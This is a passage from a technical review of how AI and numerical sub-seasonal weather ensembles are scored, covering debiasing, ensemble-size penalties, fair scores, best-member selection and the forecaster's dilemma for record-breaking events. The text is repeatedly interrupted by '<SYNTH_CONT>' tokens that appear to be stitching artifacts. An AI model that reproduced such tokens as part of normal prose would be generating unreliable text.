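Debiasing every variable is ECMWF's standard practice, but it may produce a weaker rain forecast than leaving rain uncorrected. Guan and colleagues treated rain differently in Persistence++, the part of their correction that blends the forecast with recent weather. They set the category boundaries for temperature and pressure from ECMWF's reforecasts, but used past weather for rain. A careful comparison would report ECMWF's forecasts with and without debiasing and compare the AI model with the better version for each variable.

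Chen and colleagues calculated the boundaries between their three categories separately for each model, so their RPSS comparison uses debiased ECMWF forecasts. Numerical forecasts corrected by machine learning, as in PBC, are an even stronger baseline.

### Unequal ensembles

FuXi-S2S and TianXing-S2S each had 51 members in these tests, while the ECMWF reforecasts had 11. Ordinary probability scores penalise the smaller ensemble even when the two models are equally good.

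To see why, take an event with climatological probability *p* and a model with no skill, whose *M* members are independent random draws from the climatology. The forecast probability *F* is the share of members in which the event happens. The outcome *O* is 1 if the event happens in reality and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the squared error (*F* − *O*)², so lower is better.

A forecaster who always gives the climatological probability has an expected score of:

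E[(*p* − *O*)²] = *p*(1 − *p*)

The ensemble also averages *p*, but its forecast varies by chance from one date to the next. This adds the variance of *F*:

E[(*F* − *O*)²] = *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*

The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the second result to the first:

BSS = 1 − (1 + 1/*M*) = −1/*M*

The probability *p* cancels, so the penalty is the same for mild and extreme thresholds. It is also the same for the RPSS, which sums squared errors of this kind over several thresholds. A model with no skill therefore has an expected score of −0.09 with 11 members and −0.02 with 51. This 0.07 gap is about as large as the real skill of ECMWF's debiased temperature and pressure forecasts at weeks three and four, which is 0.06 to 0.11.

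Having a limited number of members lowers the skill scores of models with real skill by nearly the same amount. An ensemble is reliable if events happen as often as it forecasts, so that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. If a reliable ensemble would have a skill score of *S* with unlimited members, its score with *M* members is *S* − (1 − *S*)/*M*.

| Members | Score with no skill | Score with a true skill of 0.10 |
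|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| 51 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 101 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

An 11-member ensemble needs a true skill of more than 1/12, or about 0.08, just to match climatology. With 51 members, 0.02 is enough.

"Fair" scores remove this penalty. They estimate how much of the squared error comes from having few members, and subtract it. For the Brier score:

fair Brier score = (*F* − *O*)² − *F*(1 − *F*)/(*M* − 1)

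On average, the subtracted term equals the chance variation of *F*, so a model with no skill now has an expected skill score of zero however many members it has. If 2 of 11 members show a hot week and the week is not hot, the ordinary score is 0.033 and the fair score is 0.018. The fair CRPS, which developers also use in training, makes the same kind of correction for whole distributions.

#### What the two AI papers did

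Chen and colleagues define the RPSS and BSS without correcting for ensemble size. They write that they limited FuXi-S2S to 51 members to keep the comparison with ECMWF fair. ECMWF's real-time ensemble had 51 members in 2017–2021, but for those years they scored its 11-member reforecasts instead. They also found that FuXi-S2S improved further with 101 members, which shows that ensemble size affects the scores.

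This makes some of their findings hard to interpret. For the wettest tenth, ECMWF's global BSS was negative at every lead time, while that of FuXi-S2S was positive for week three and for both two-week periods. The difference in ensemble size alone could produce that pattern if both models had a little real skill, and it could partly explain why FuXi-S2S beat climatology over a larger area. The tropical result for single weeks is more convincing, because ECMWF's model did better there despite its smaller ensemble.

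Ensemble size also affects scores for the average of the members, since averaging more members removes more noise. If a reliable system's average would have a correlation of 0.32 with the outcome given unlimited members, the expected correlation is 0.30 with 51 members and 0.24 with 11. Chen and colleagues compare averages of 51 members with averages of 11 in both their rain correlations and their MJO result. ECMWF's MJO comparison for AIFS-SUBS avoids this problem because both models had ten members.

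Mu and colleagues call their comparison fair because all the models shared the same start dates and grid. They do not mention fair scores or give formulas for their scores. They report that TianXing-S2S had a CRPS up to 12% lower than ECMWF's model at lead times beyond ten days. If they used the ordinary CRPS, increasing a reliable ensemble from ECMWF's 11 members to TianXing-S2S's 51 would lower its score by 6.5%, so ensemble size could account for about half of the largest gain. They acknowledge the issue in one case study, where they attribute the narrow range of ECMWF's week-four forecasts partly to its 11 members. Ensemble size does not affect their comparison between TianXing-S2S and FuXi-S2S, because both had 51 members.

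The AI models may still be better than ECMWF's, but these scores cannot show by how much. A fair score would help, as would using ECMWF's real-time forecasts, which had 51 members throughout both test periods and are available in the S2S database.

ECMWF used the fair CRPS for its five-year test of AIFS-SUBS, with ten members for each model. In its analysis of the real-time competition, it compared 200 AIFS-SUBS members with 51 from the IFS, about half the IFS's operational ensemble, and reported no correction for ensemble size. For a model with no skill, the larger ensemble's expected advantage is only 0.015. But the average score of AIFS-SUBS in 2025 was about 0.03, so the difference in size could affect which model came out slightly ahead.

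Ordinary scores are still useful for judging the forecasts that people receive. If an AI model can produce 1,000 members with little computing, its users benefit from the extra members, and a fair score does not measure that benefit. For this comparison, the numerical model should be scored with its full operational ensemble of 101 members.

### Years kept out of training

An AI model can seem more accurate than it is when tested on years it trained on, because it may have learned details of those years that will not recur. Chen and colleagues trained FuXi-S2S on 1950–2016 and tested it on 2017–2021. Mu and colleagues trained TianXing-S2S on 1979–2015, set aside 2016–2017 for validation, and tested it on 2018–2021. Developers use validation years to choose between versions of a model, because choosing by test results could favor a version that did well on the test years by chance.

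Training years can still affect the comparison through debiasing. Chen and colleagues calculated FuXi-S2S's climatology from its reforecasts for 2002–2016, all training years. If the model is more accurate on those years than on new ones, its bias will look too small and debiasing will not remove all of it, which would put the AI model at a disadvantage. The same could happen with TianXing-S2S, since 13 of the 15 years in its climatology were training years. In its five-year test, ECMWF avoided the problem by comparing each year with the other four test years.

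When testing forecasts of record-breaking events, researchers also need to check that the models' training data end no later than the period used to define the records. Biegert and colleagues defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for 1979–2017. One of their models, Aurora, was also trained on data from 2018–2020, which may have included values beyond that range. They think this is unlikely to have changed their conclusions.

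Keeping more years for testing an AI model leaves fewer for training it. ECMWF notes that sub-seasonal researchers typically test on around twenty years, which is possible with a numerical model because it does not learn from a training record in the same way. The five years ECMWF kept for testing AIFS-SUBS contained only four major sudden stratospheric warmings, which it considers too few to draw firm conclusions about how well the model forecasts their effects on surface weather.

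## What ensemble spread and the best member can and cannot show

Skill scores have to be calculated over hundreds of forecasts, so papers on AI models often add a figure of one extreme event, which is easier to grasp. The figure may plot the spread of the ensemble members around the event or map the forecast from the member that came closest. Such a figure is not enough to show that the ensemble is well built or that the forecast succeeded, because a large enough ensemble will produce one without any skill.

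### From members to a reliable probability

A forecast probability is the share of ensemble members that predict an event, so it depends partly on which members happened to be generated. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a forecast made ten days ahead for a hot day in Shreveport, Louisiana, in August 2023. In an AI ensemble of 58 members, 10 passed the threshold for extreme heat, a probability of 17%. By resampling the members, the researchers estimated that chance alone could have put this figure anywhere from 8.6% to 28%. When they ran the same system with 7,424 members, 1,340 passed the threshold, a probability of 18% with a range of 17.1% to 18.9%.

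The extra members reduce only this sampling noise, not any error that all of them share.

An event can also have a probability well above zero in a model even if no ensemble member shows it. If that probability is 10%, an 11-member ensemble will contain no example of the event 31% of the time.

The heat did arrive in Shreveport, but one outcome can't confirm or refute the 18%. Checking reliability (whether events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time) takes many forecasts. Even if the forecasts are reliable, an event given a 20% chance on 100 independent occasions could easily happen as few as 12 times or as many as 28. High probabilities of an extreme week are even harder to check because models seldom issue them three weeks ahead.

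A reliable forecast can be useless. In a stable climate, a forecaster who gives every week a 20% chance of falling in the hottest fifth is perfectly reliable but has no skill. A useful forecast has to differ from climatology and still be reliable.

### Comparing the spread with the error

Most papers report a simpler check than reliability itself, which is whether the spread is as large as the typical error. Suppose that on each date the members and the real outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². This is the ideal case, in which the real weather behaves like one more member. The average of *M* members differs from the centre of the distribution by chance, with variance σ²/*M*. The outcome differs from the centre with variance σ². Adding the two gives the expected squared error of the ensemble mean:

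mean squared error = σ² + σ²/*M* = average ensemble variance × (*M* + 1)/*M*

Researchers usually take the square root of both sides and divide the spread by the error, which gives the spread–skill ratio. With many members it should be close to 1. A lower value means the ensemble is overconfident, with members too close together for the size of its errors.

The rank histogram is a related check. For each forecast, the researcher sorts the *M* members from coldest to hottest and records whether the outcome falls below them all, above them all, or in one of the gaps between neighbours. If the outcome behaves like another member, it is equally likely to land in any of these *M* + 1 slots, so a chart of the counts over many forecasts should be flat. When the spread is too small, outcomes fall too often in the two end slots and the chart is U-shaped. Too much spread produces a hump in the middle,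 and a constant bias makes the chart slope.

Even with a perfect ensemble of *M* members, the outcome will fall outside the members' range with probability 2/(*M* + 1). The table shows what to expect from perfect ensembles of different sizes.

| Members | Spread–skill ratio | Outcomes outside the members' range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 51 | 0.99 | 4% |
| 101 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 7,424 | 1.00 | 0.03% |

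Passing both checks is not evidence of skill. Members drawn at random from the climatology pass them perfectly, because the outcome is also a draw from the climatology.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose the real uncertainty is 1.0 °C in settled weather and 2.6 °C in unsettled weather, and the two are equally common. An ensemble with a constant spread of 2.0 °C will have a ratio close to 1. But it will give a probability of about 7% that the temperature will be more than 3 °C above the ensemble mean, while the correct probability is 0.1% in settled weather and 12% in unsettled weather.

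Developers can tune the size of the spread without improving the forecast much. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) turned three AI models that normally produce a single forecast into 50-member ensembles by adding noise to the starting conditions. They tried four methods of adding noise and adjusted the amount for each. Simple random noise gave about as realistic a spread as methods designed to find the fastest-growing errors. Up to ten days ahead, these ensembles still had less probabilistic skill than the IFS and ECMWF's purpose-built AI ensemble, and the choice of model mattered more than the type of noise.

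### Why one event can test neither

A single event gives one error for the ensemble mean and one rank for the observation among the members. In a perfect ensemble every rank is equally likely, so no single rank contradicts it. The error is no more informative, because a perfect ensemble also produces some large errors. If the spread is 2 °C, about a third of errors should exceed 2 °C and about one in twenty should exceed 4 °C. Estimating the spread–skill ratio to within about 10% takes about 50 independent forecasts, and estimating it to within 5% takes about 200.

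An outcome outside the ensemble's range is weak evidence of a fault, especially if the ensemble is small. If the distributions are bell-shaped, an 11-member ensemble with only half the spread it should have would miss the outcome in this way 45% of the time, compared with 17% for a perfect ensemble. A miss is therefore less than three times as likely with the fault as without it. With 51 members the figures are 27% and 4%, so a miss is stronger evidence.

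That calculation holds only if someone chose the date before knowing the outcome, but case studies usually start from an extreme event. Starting a forecast twice a week for four years produces about 420 forecasts. With a perfect 51-member ensemble, the outcome should be hotter than every member in about eight of them. A researcher who picks the most extreme heat wave of those years may well pick one of those eight.

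A wide spread that includes the event is no better evidence of the model's skill. The range of a 51-member ensemble with no information beyond climatology will include 96% of outcomes. A plot of one event is informative only if it shows how far the members differ from the model's usual range for that time of year.

For the sudden stratospheric warming of January 2009, ECMWF compared forecasts started on 13 January, about eleven days before the polar winds reversed. Five of the ten AIFS-SUBS members predicted the reversal, and none of the ten IFS members did. With so few members, chance can strongly affect these counts. The underlying probability could be as low as 19% for AIFS-SUBS and as high as 31% for the IFS. The models may well have differed that day, but the comparison does not show how often AIFS-SUBS gives similar odds when no warming follows.

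### Measured spread at two to six weeks

Most published measurements are for shorter ranges, and they show that the spread of AI ensembles matches their error better as lead time increases. *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) describes an AI ensemble with too little spread in the first days. Its spread-to-error ratio approached 1 by days 5 to 10 and stayed there to day 15, while its rank histograms changed from U-shaped to nearly flat. The IFS histograms changed similarly. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports the same tendency for another 50-member AI ensemble.

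Part of the improvement may come from the test getting easier. As a forecast loses its connection to the starting conditions, its members spread out towards the model's own climatology, and the outcome becomes close to a random draw from the real climatology. An ensemble can then pass largely by having realistic weather variability, so a ratio near 1 is easier to achieve in week five than in week one.

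The most detailed results for week four come from an early system at Microsoft. In *An ensemble of data-driven weather prediction models for operational sub-seasonal forecasting*, Weyn, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran five AI models from 20 sets of starting conditions each and compared the resulting 100 members with ECMWF's 100-member ensemble over the second half of 2023. For near-surface temperature, the AI ensemble's spread–skill ratio was about 0.9, nearly the same as for ECMWF's raw forecasts. Debiasing raised ECMWF's ratio to almost 1.

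Debiasing can raise the ratio of spread to error without adding any spread, because systematic error is part of the total error. A bias half as large as the spread lowers a ratio of 1 to 0.89. A low ratio can therefore come from a biased model as well as from one whose members are too similar.

The week-four rank histogram for Weyn and colleagues' AI ensemble was clearly U-shaped, even after they corrected the ensemble's average bias. The likely cause is too little spread, since they had trained the models on squared error. Using five different models increased the spread; an ensemble of the same size built from their best single design had substantially less, especially in the first weeks. When they pooled their members with ECMWF's, the histogram became nearly flat. The pooled ensemble also scored slightly better than debiased ECMWF forecasts alone, which suggests that the two systems make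 partly different errors.

Newer models use probabilistic training, and their reported spread is better. Lang and colleagues ran 46-day forecasts from 260 start dates in 2018–2022, with eight members each. For a wind-based MJO index, the average spread closely matched the error at all lead times. For the 500 hPa circulation outside the tropics, the model had too much spread in the first two weeks. Lang and colleagues think this was because the starting conditions came from the IFS and included extra perturbations that the AI model probably did not need.

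Mu and colleagues report that between days 11 and 42, TianXing-S2S had a spread-to-error ratio closer to 1 than FuXi-S2S. Its ratio was also closer to 1 than that of ECMWF's model for temperature, rain and the 500 hPa circulation. But without a correction for ensemble size, even a perfect ensemble of 11 members, the size of the ECMWF reforecasts, would have a ratio of 0.96, or 0.91 if the researchers calculated the spread with *M* instead of *M* − 1 in the denominator. The comparison with FuXi-S2S does not have this problem.

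*VistaCast* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes a 51-member AI model that forecasts 44 days ahead. Hou and Wang report that, in a test covering only 2022, it had the ratio closest to 1 after week two for most of the variables they compared. They trained it on chains of up to 42 days, far longer than those used for FuXi-S2S or AIFS-SUBS, which should help control the spread. They also widen the ensemble directly by multiplying the large-scale differences between members at each daily step by a factor that grows from 1.00 at the start to 1.05 on day 44. This is a legitimate way to calibrate an ensemble, but the ratio then partly reflects the adjustment.

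These measurements suggest that recent AI ensembles have about the right amount of spread on average at two to six weeks. They do not establish that extreme weeks given a 20% chance occur 20% of the time. An average of squared errors mostly reflects ordinary weather, so a model can have the right overall spread and still produce too few very hot or very wet weeks. Weyn and colleagues say they did not evaluate extremes.

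### The arithmetic of the best member

The best member is the one that turns out, after the event, to lie closest to what happened. Suppose a model has no skill at all, and its members are independent draws from the climatology. The chance that at least one of *M* members falls in the hottest 5% is 1 − 0.95^*M*. The same formula works for rarer events:

| Members | At least one in the hottest 5% | At least one in the hottest 1% | At least one in the hottest 0.1% |
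|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 43% | 10% | 1% |
| 51 | 93% | 40% | 5% |
| 101 | 99% | 64% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A "hit" by the best of 51 members therefore does not require skill, and can occur even when the forecast wrongly lowered the chance of the event. If a model lowers the chance of a week in the hottest 5% from 5% to 2%, at least one of the 51 members will still predict such a week 64% of the time.

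Ensemble size also affects how close the best member comes to the outcome. If weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 °C and the outcome is at the threshold of the hottest 5%, the closest of 11 random draws from a bell-shaped climatology will miss by 1.1 °C on average. With 51 draws, the average miss falls to 0.3 °C.

Mu and colleagues present case studies of a heat wave and a period of heavy rain in China in 2018. For forecasts made four weeks ahead, they show each model's ensemble mean beside its "best-performing member", with the average error printed on each map. They chose the best member from 51 for TianXing-S2S and FuXi-S2S, and from 11 for ECMWF. A whole map is harder to match by luck than a single number, but a larger ensemble still gives more chances of a lucky match. Comparing the ensemble means in the same figures avoids this kind of selection, although the events themselves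 were hand-picked.

Two simple checks would make a best-member comparison fairer. The researchers could repeatedly draw 11 of the 51 AI members at random, to match the size of ECMWF's ensemble, and average the error of the best member in each draw. They could also compare the event with 51 maps from the same calendar week in past years. If the best of those maps matches the event as well as the best AI member does, the AI member's match is not evidence of skill.

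Evaluating the best member, however fair, has no direct use for a forecaster because, as Mahesh and colleagues point out, nobody can know in advance which member will be best. Four weeks before a heat wave, the member that predicts it looks no more credible than the one that predicts a cool spell.

### Counting members instead

Comparing the share of members near the event with the usual share is more informative. If 6 of 51 debiased members fall in the hottest 5%, the forecast probability is 12%, more than twice the usual 5%. Domeisen and colleagues reported such shares for past extremes, counting the members beyond a threshold.

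Small counts of extreme members need careful interpretation because they can occur by chance. With no signal, six or more of 51 members will fall in the hottest 5% about 4% of the time. With 11 members, two or more will do so about 10% of the time, even though two of 11 is 18%, well above the expected 5%.

The same approach works for maps. The researcher decides in advance how similar a member has to be to the event to count as a match, for example by setting a minimum correlation and a minimum strength. The model's reforecasts for the same week in other years show what share of members usually match. If 10% of members match the event and 2% of reforecast members do, the forecast made that pattern five times as likely as normal. The researcher has to repeat the count for many dates, including those on which nothing unusual happened, to find out whether such a shift is reliable.

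### What a single member can show

An extreme member shows that the model can produce such an event. This is useful to know about AI models because blurring or the scarcity of extremes in the training data could prevent it. If none of several thousand members reached a temperature that has actually occurred, something would be wrong with the model.

A member can also show a sequence of weather that leads to the event, and meteorologists use operational ensembles this way. Mahesh and colleagues cite work on the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, in which the most accurate members had correctly forecast a band of moist air moving inland and releasing heat as its moisture condensed. In another study of that event, members with higher temperatures had less cloud and higher pressure aloft. For a cold outbreak, the best members were those that had predicted two particular disturbances in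 the large-scale flow. These findings come from comparing members, since a single successful member cannot show which of its features mattered.

Mu and colleagues looked for early signs of the heat wave in the best member of their forecast. They calculated which parts of the soil moisture map most affected the model's temperature forecast for week four. Both ten days and one day before the heat wave, these areas overlapped with unusually dry soil in the region. This fits the known effect of dry soil on heat. In a separate test on all 51 members, scrambling the land data also increased the error more than scrambling any other group of inputs. But to show that dry soil distinguished the members that predicted the heat wave from those that missed it, they would need to examine the members that missed it too.

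A model can also produce the right extreme from the wrong preceding weather. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes an AI model that generates weather sequences ending in a chosen extreme, which avoids searching a huge ensemble for the few members that reach it. Each generated ensemble has 1,000 members and covers 66 hours. At the start of the sequences, the circulation patterns differed almost as much as they do in ordinary forecasts after 66 hours, so many different situations could lead to the same extreme. For the Pacific Northwest heat wave, however, the generated sequences were already too warm at the start and stayed warm, whereas the real heat intensified rapidly.

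Researchers can also pool members to study events that are rare in the observations. ECMWF counted every stratospheric warming in its winter reforecasts for 2007–2011, whether or not it actually happened, and found 112 between days 10 and 36 in AIFS-SUBS and 98 in the IFS. About half the warmings in each model had a strong effect at the surface. This is good evidence that AIFS-SUBS produces warmings about as often as the IFS, with similar surface effects, but it does not test whether the model predicts them at the right time.

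### Very large ensembles

Mahesh and colleagues make the most serious case for looking at extreme members. They trained 29 versions of an AI model and ran each from 256 slightly different starting states, which gave 7,424 members for every day of summer 2023. Each forecast ran for 15 days. The experiment took three days on 256 graphics processors and produced about two petabytes of data. An ensemble of this size would take too much computing to be practical with a numerical model.

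The large ensemble was meant to sample the far tail of the forecast distribution. In a bell-shaped distribution, the most extreme of 50 members usually lies a little over two standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 7,424 lies about four away. At ten days, increasing the ensemble size reduced the error of the best member by up to 50%, with the largest gains for the most extreme events. The additional members provided many more examples of extreme weather to study, but improved the score for the forecast as a whole by less than 5%.

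When the observed temperature was four standard deviations above normal, around ten or more of the huge ensemble's 7,424 members were at least as hot. If local temperatures followed a bell curve, the same number of random draws from the climatology would include only about 0.2 that hot on average. The true contrast is smaller because real temperatures depart from a bell curve and have warmed since the reference years, but it still suggests that the ensemble had information about these extremes ten days ahead.

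Mahesh and colleagues also found that in 3.5% of cases, no IFS member was as hot as the outcome. The huge ensemble included most of these outcomes. Ensemble size, rather than a weakness of the numerical model, can explain most of the IFS's misses, because even a perfect 50-member ensemble would have no member hot enough in 2% of all cases, and in up to 4% if only warmer-than-normal outcomes count, as in this comparison.

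The huge ensemble still misses more outcomes than a perfect one would. At ten days it covered almost 99% of outcomes, where an outcome counted as covered only if more than one or two members fell beyond it. Under the same rule, a perfect ensemble of 7,424 members would miss fewer than 1 in 1,000. The extra misses probably come from errors that the members share, and Mahesh and colleagues suggest bias in the ensemble mean as one possible cause.

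Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, used the same forecasts to ask how much hotter that summer could have become. They acknowledge that the highest value in a sample keeps rising as the sample grows, whether or not the extra members contain any information. They therefore used the 99.9th percentile, which approaches a fixed value as members are added. They justify the large ensemble by its coverage of real events, since it missed 0.6% of the summer's heat extremes and the 50-member IFS missed 5.8%.

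A statistical alternative that needs less computing is to fit a curve to the hottest values in a small ensemble and extend it. Risser and colleagues tested this on 58 members of their own ensemble. The estimates of the 99.9th percentile were on average about 0.25 °C too low, and the uncertainty ranges were nearly 3 °C wide. They also applied the method to the IFS ensemble, and the huge AI ensemble still gave hotter extremes than the extended IFS curve over about 30% of the world's land. Some of this difference may reflect bias, because the two models' average temperatures differed in many places and the AI model has no soil moisture input.

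All these results are for ten days ahead, a lead time the researchers chose because the ensemble mean was still more accurate than climatology, so the members were possible continuations of the actual weather. Several weeks ahead, an extreme member mostly shows what kinds of weather the model can produce. Risser and colleagues say that estimating how often such extremes recur would require a different study design, with more start dates and longer forecasts.

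At three to six weeks, the main benefit of a very large ensemble would be to detect small changes in the odds of rare events. If the probability of a week in the hottest 1% doubles, the expected number of members showing such a week in a 51-member ensemble rises from about 0.5 to 1, which cannot be distinguished from chance. With the 1,000 members that ECMWF envisages for AIFS-SUBS, it would rise from 10 to 20.

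## Which scores are fair to rare events

A score for extreme weeks should measure how good an ensemble's probabilities are. Judging each model only on the weeks when an extreme occurred rewards exaggerated forecasts, which is one reason studies of record-breaking weather have reached opposite conclusions about AI.

### The Brier score and the ranked probability score

As explained above, the Brier score (BS) is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a yes-or-no event and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Averaged over many forecasts, it gives the Brier skill score (BSS):

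BSS = 1 − BS / BS(climatology)

Even a very useful forecast of a rare event can have a low Brier skill score (BSS). Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of a week in the hottest 5% on one date in ten and about 3% on all other dates, and these probabilities match how often such weeks occur. For reliable forecasts, the BSS equals the variance of the forecast probabilities divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the climatological probability. Here that is 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.05. At a single place, this advantage over climatology would reach twice its standard error after roughly 1,000 independent forecasts.

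The ranked probability score (RPS) extends the idea to ordered categories, such as fifths of the climatology from coldest to hottest. With *K* categories, let *F*ₖ be the forecast probability of category *k* or any colder one, and let *O*ₖ be 1 if the outcome fell in that range and 0 otherwise. Then:

RPS = Σₖ (*F*ₖ − *O*ₖ)², for *k* = 1 to *K* − 1

RPSS = 1 − average RPS / average RPS(climatology)

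Each term in the ranked probability score is a Brier score for one boundary between categories. The sum of these terms penalizes large misses more than near ones. A forecaster who is certain of the hottest fifth scores 1 if the week falls in the second-hottest fifth and 4 if it falls in the coldest.

The RPSS over fifths is a weak measure of skill at forecasting extremes. Climatology has an expected RPS of 0.80, and only 0.16 of that comes from the boundary of the hottest fifth. A week that barely enters the hottest fifth also counts the same as the hottest week on record. A model can therefore get a good RPSS from ordinary warm and cool weeks and still give poor odds for the top 5%, so studies of extremes need a BSS at a high threshold as well.

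### The forecaster's dilemma

A forecaster who knows nothing about any particular week could always give a 12% chance that it will be among the hottest 5%, as if 6 of 51 ensemble members showed such a week. The table compares this forecast with other constant forecasts.

| Probability given every week | Squared error when the extreme happens | Squared error when it does not | Average over all weeks | BSS |
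|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (climatology) | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 12% | 0.77 | 0.014 | 0.052 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −4.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | −19 |

For an extreme that occurs in 5% of weeks, a forecast that always gives it a 12% chance has a Brier score 14% better than climatology when only the extreme weeks are scored, and a forecast that always gives it a 100% chance scores perfectly. Over all weeks, both score worse than climatology. Similarly, a case study in which one model had six ensemble members in the hottest 5% and another had three can't show whether the first model forecast better or just predicts heat more often.

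Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public usually judges forecasts this way, after a disaster, which makes a forecaster who always predicts calamity look wise. They simulated three forecasters of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance, which accounts for a third of the variance. Another always forecasts the long-term average. The "extremist" has the same information as the perfect one but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

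| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-term average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when only extremes are counted. It still scores best on extremes when each forecaster gives a full probability distribution instead of a single number.

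Lerch and colleagues also found that the distortion grows as the predictable signal weakens, so it is a particular danger at sub-seasonal lead times. In their simulation, the extremist's squared error on extremes is 24% lower than the perfect forecaster's. If only a tenth of the variance were predictable, the same exaggeration would make it 83% lower.

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, RPS and CRPS are all proper. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If the outcome *y* has true probability density *g*(*y*) and the weight is *w*(*y*), the forecast with the best expected score is a density proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) instead of *g*(*y*). When the weight is 1 for extremes and 0 for everything else, forecasters get the best expected score by always putting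 all the probability on extremes.

### Weighting by threshold

The remedy is to choose the thresholds that matter before the event and keep every forecast in the test. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over all possible thresholds *z*, and its threshold-weighted version counts some of them more than others:

twCRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*, and **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome *y* was no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. For heat, researchers usually set *w*(*z*) to 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it. This gives the same result as replacing every forecast and observed temperature below the threshold with the threshold.

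Suppose the threshold is 25 °C, and two of ten members forecast 27 °C while the rest stay below the threshold. If the week turns out cool, the forecast receives a small penalty of 0.2² × 2 = 0.08 for the false alarm. If the temperature reaches 27 °C, the penalty is 0.8² × 2 = 1.28. A forecast with no member above 25 °C would score 0 in the cool week and 2 in the hot one. The 20% warning therefore has the lower average penalty only if more than 10% of such warnings come true.

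With a threshold at the highest 5% of outcomes, this score ranked the three simulated forecasters correctly again: 0.018 for the perfect one, 0.019 for the long-term average and 0.575 for the extremist. The first two scores are almost equal, although the perfect forecaster can predict a third of the variance. Even with a fair score for extremes, a difference in skill can easily be too small to detect.

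Threshold weighting cannot make up for a shortage of extremes. In the first simulations by Lerch and colleagues, statistical tests based on weighted scores were no better at identifying the correct forecast than tests based on unweighted scores. A score that ignores everything below a threshold cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only below that threshold, so researchers should report an unweighted score beside it.

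Evaluators can also safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, as in a reliability check, because false alarms then count against the model.

### The case for numerical models on record-breaking weather

The scoring problem led to a dispute over forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind at lead times of ten days or less. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's numerical model. They defined a record as any value more extreme than all those in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. With each grid point and time counted separately, 2020 had about 163,000 heat records over land, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records.

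Over all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. When Zhang and colleagues counted only record-breaking events, HRES was better for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, with the largest gap in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records, and the more an event exceeded the previous record, the more they underestimated it.

To address the forecaster's dilemma, the researchers added tests that count false alarms. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, a smaller share of HRES's record forecasts were false alarms. HRES also had smaller errors when both models forecast a record. This second test selects cases by forecast, as it should, but it omits those where only one model forecast a record, whether or not the record occurred.

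They concluded that the models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data, and expected AI ensembles to have it too. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said more broadly in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that "for the most extreme and potentially high-impact events, physics-based models remain indispensable".

### One set of forecasts under several scores

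The October 2026 comparison by Biegert and colleagues covered HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using forecasts from 708 start times in 2022. The ranking of the models changed with the scoring method, which shows how much the earlier conclusion depended on the score. Zhongwei Zhang, the first author of the earlier study, was also on the team.

| Score | Cases that count | Result for record-breaking weather |
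|---|---|---|
| Outcome-weighted squared error | observed records only | HRES generally best at all lead times |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | all cases | HRES clearly worst at longer lead times, Aurora generally best |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration | all cases | no consistent winner; Aurora best for heat at day 10 |

The outcome-weighted score reproduced the main finding of Zhang and colleagues, that HRES had an advantage, but the advantage disappeared once false alarms were counted. The next table shows why, with numbers per 100 heat records that occurred, pooled over lead times of one to ten days.

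| Model | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 | 152 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 | 37 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but it forecast about 1.5 times as many as occurred, and about two-thirds of its warnings were false. The AI models forecast far too few records, as would be expected if their forecasts were blurred. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which can be too extreme as easily as not extreme enough. For cold and wind, HRES forecast about the right number of records, while the AI models again forecast too few.

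For every 100 records, HRES caught 26 more than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. Someone who acts on the forecasts as issued would do better with HRES if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, and better with Aurora if it is less harmful than that.

#### Limits of the alternative scores

The threshold-weighted squared error has a bias of its own, as Biegert and colleagues acknowledge. Let *x* be the forecast and *y* the outcome, both measured in degrees above the record, so that negative values lie below it. The score is:

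- (*x* − *y*)² for a record that the model forecast
- *y*² for a miss
- *x*² − 2*xy* for a false alarm
- 0 when the model forecast no record and none occurred

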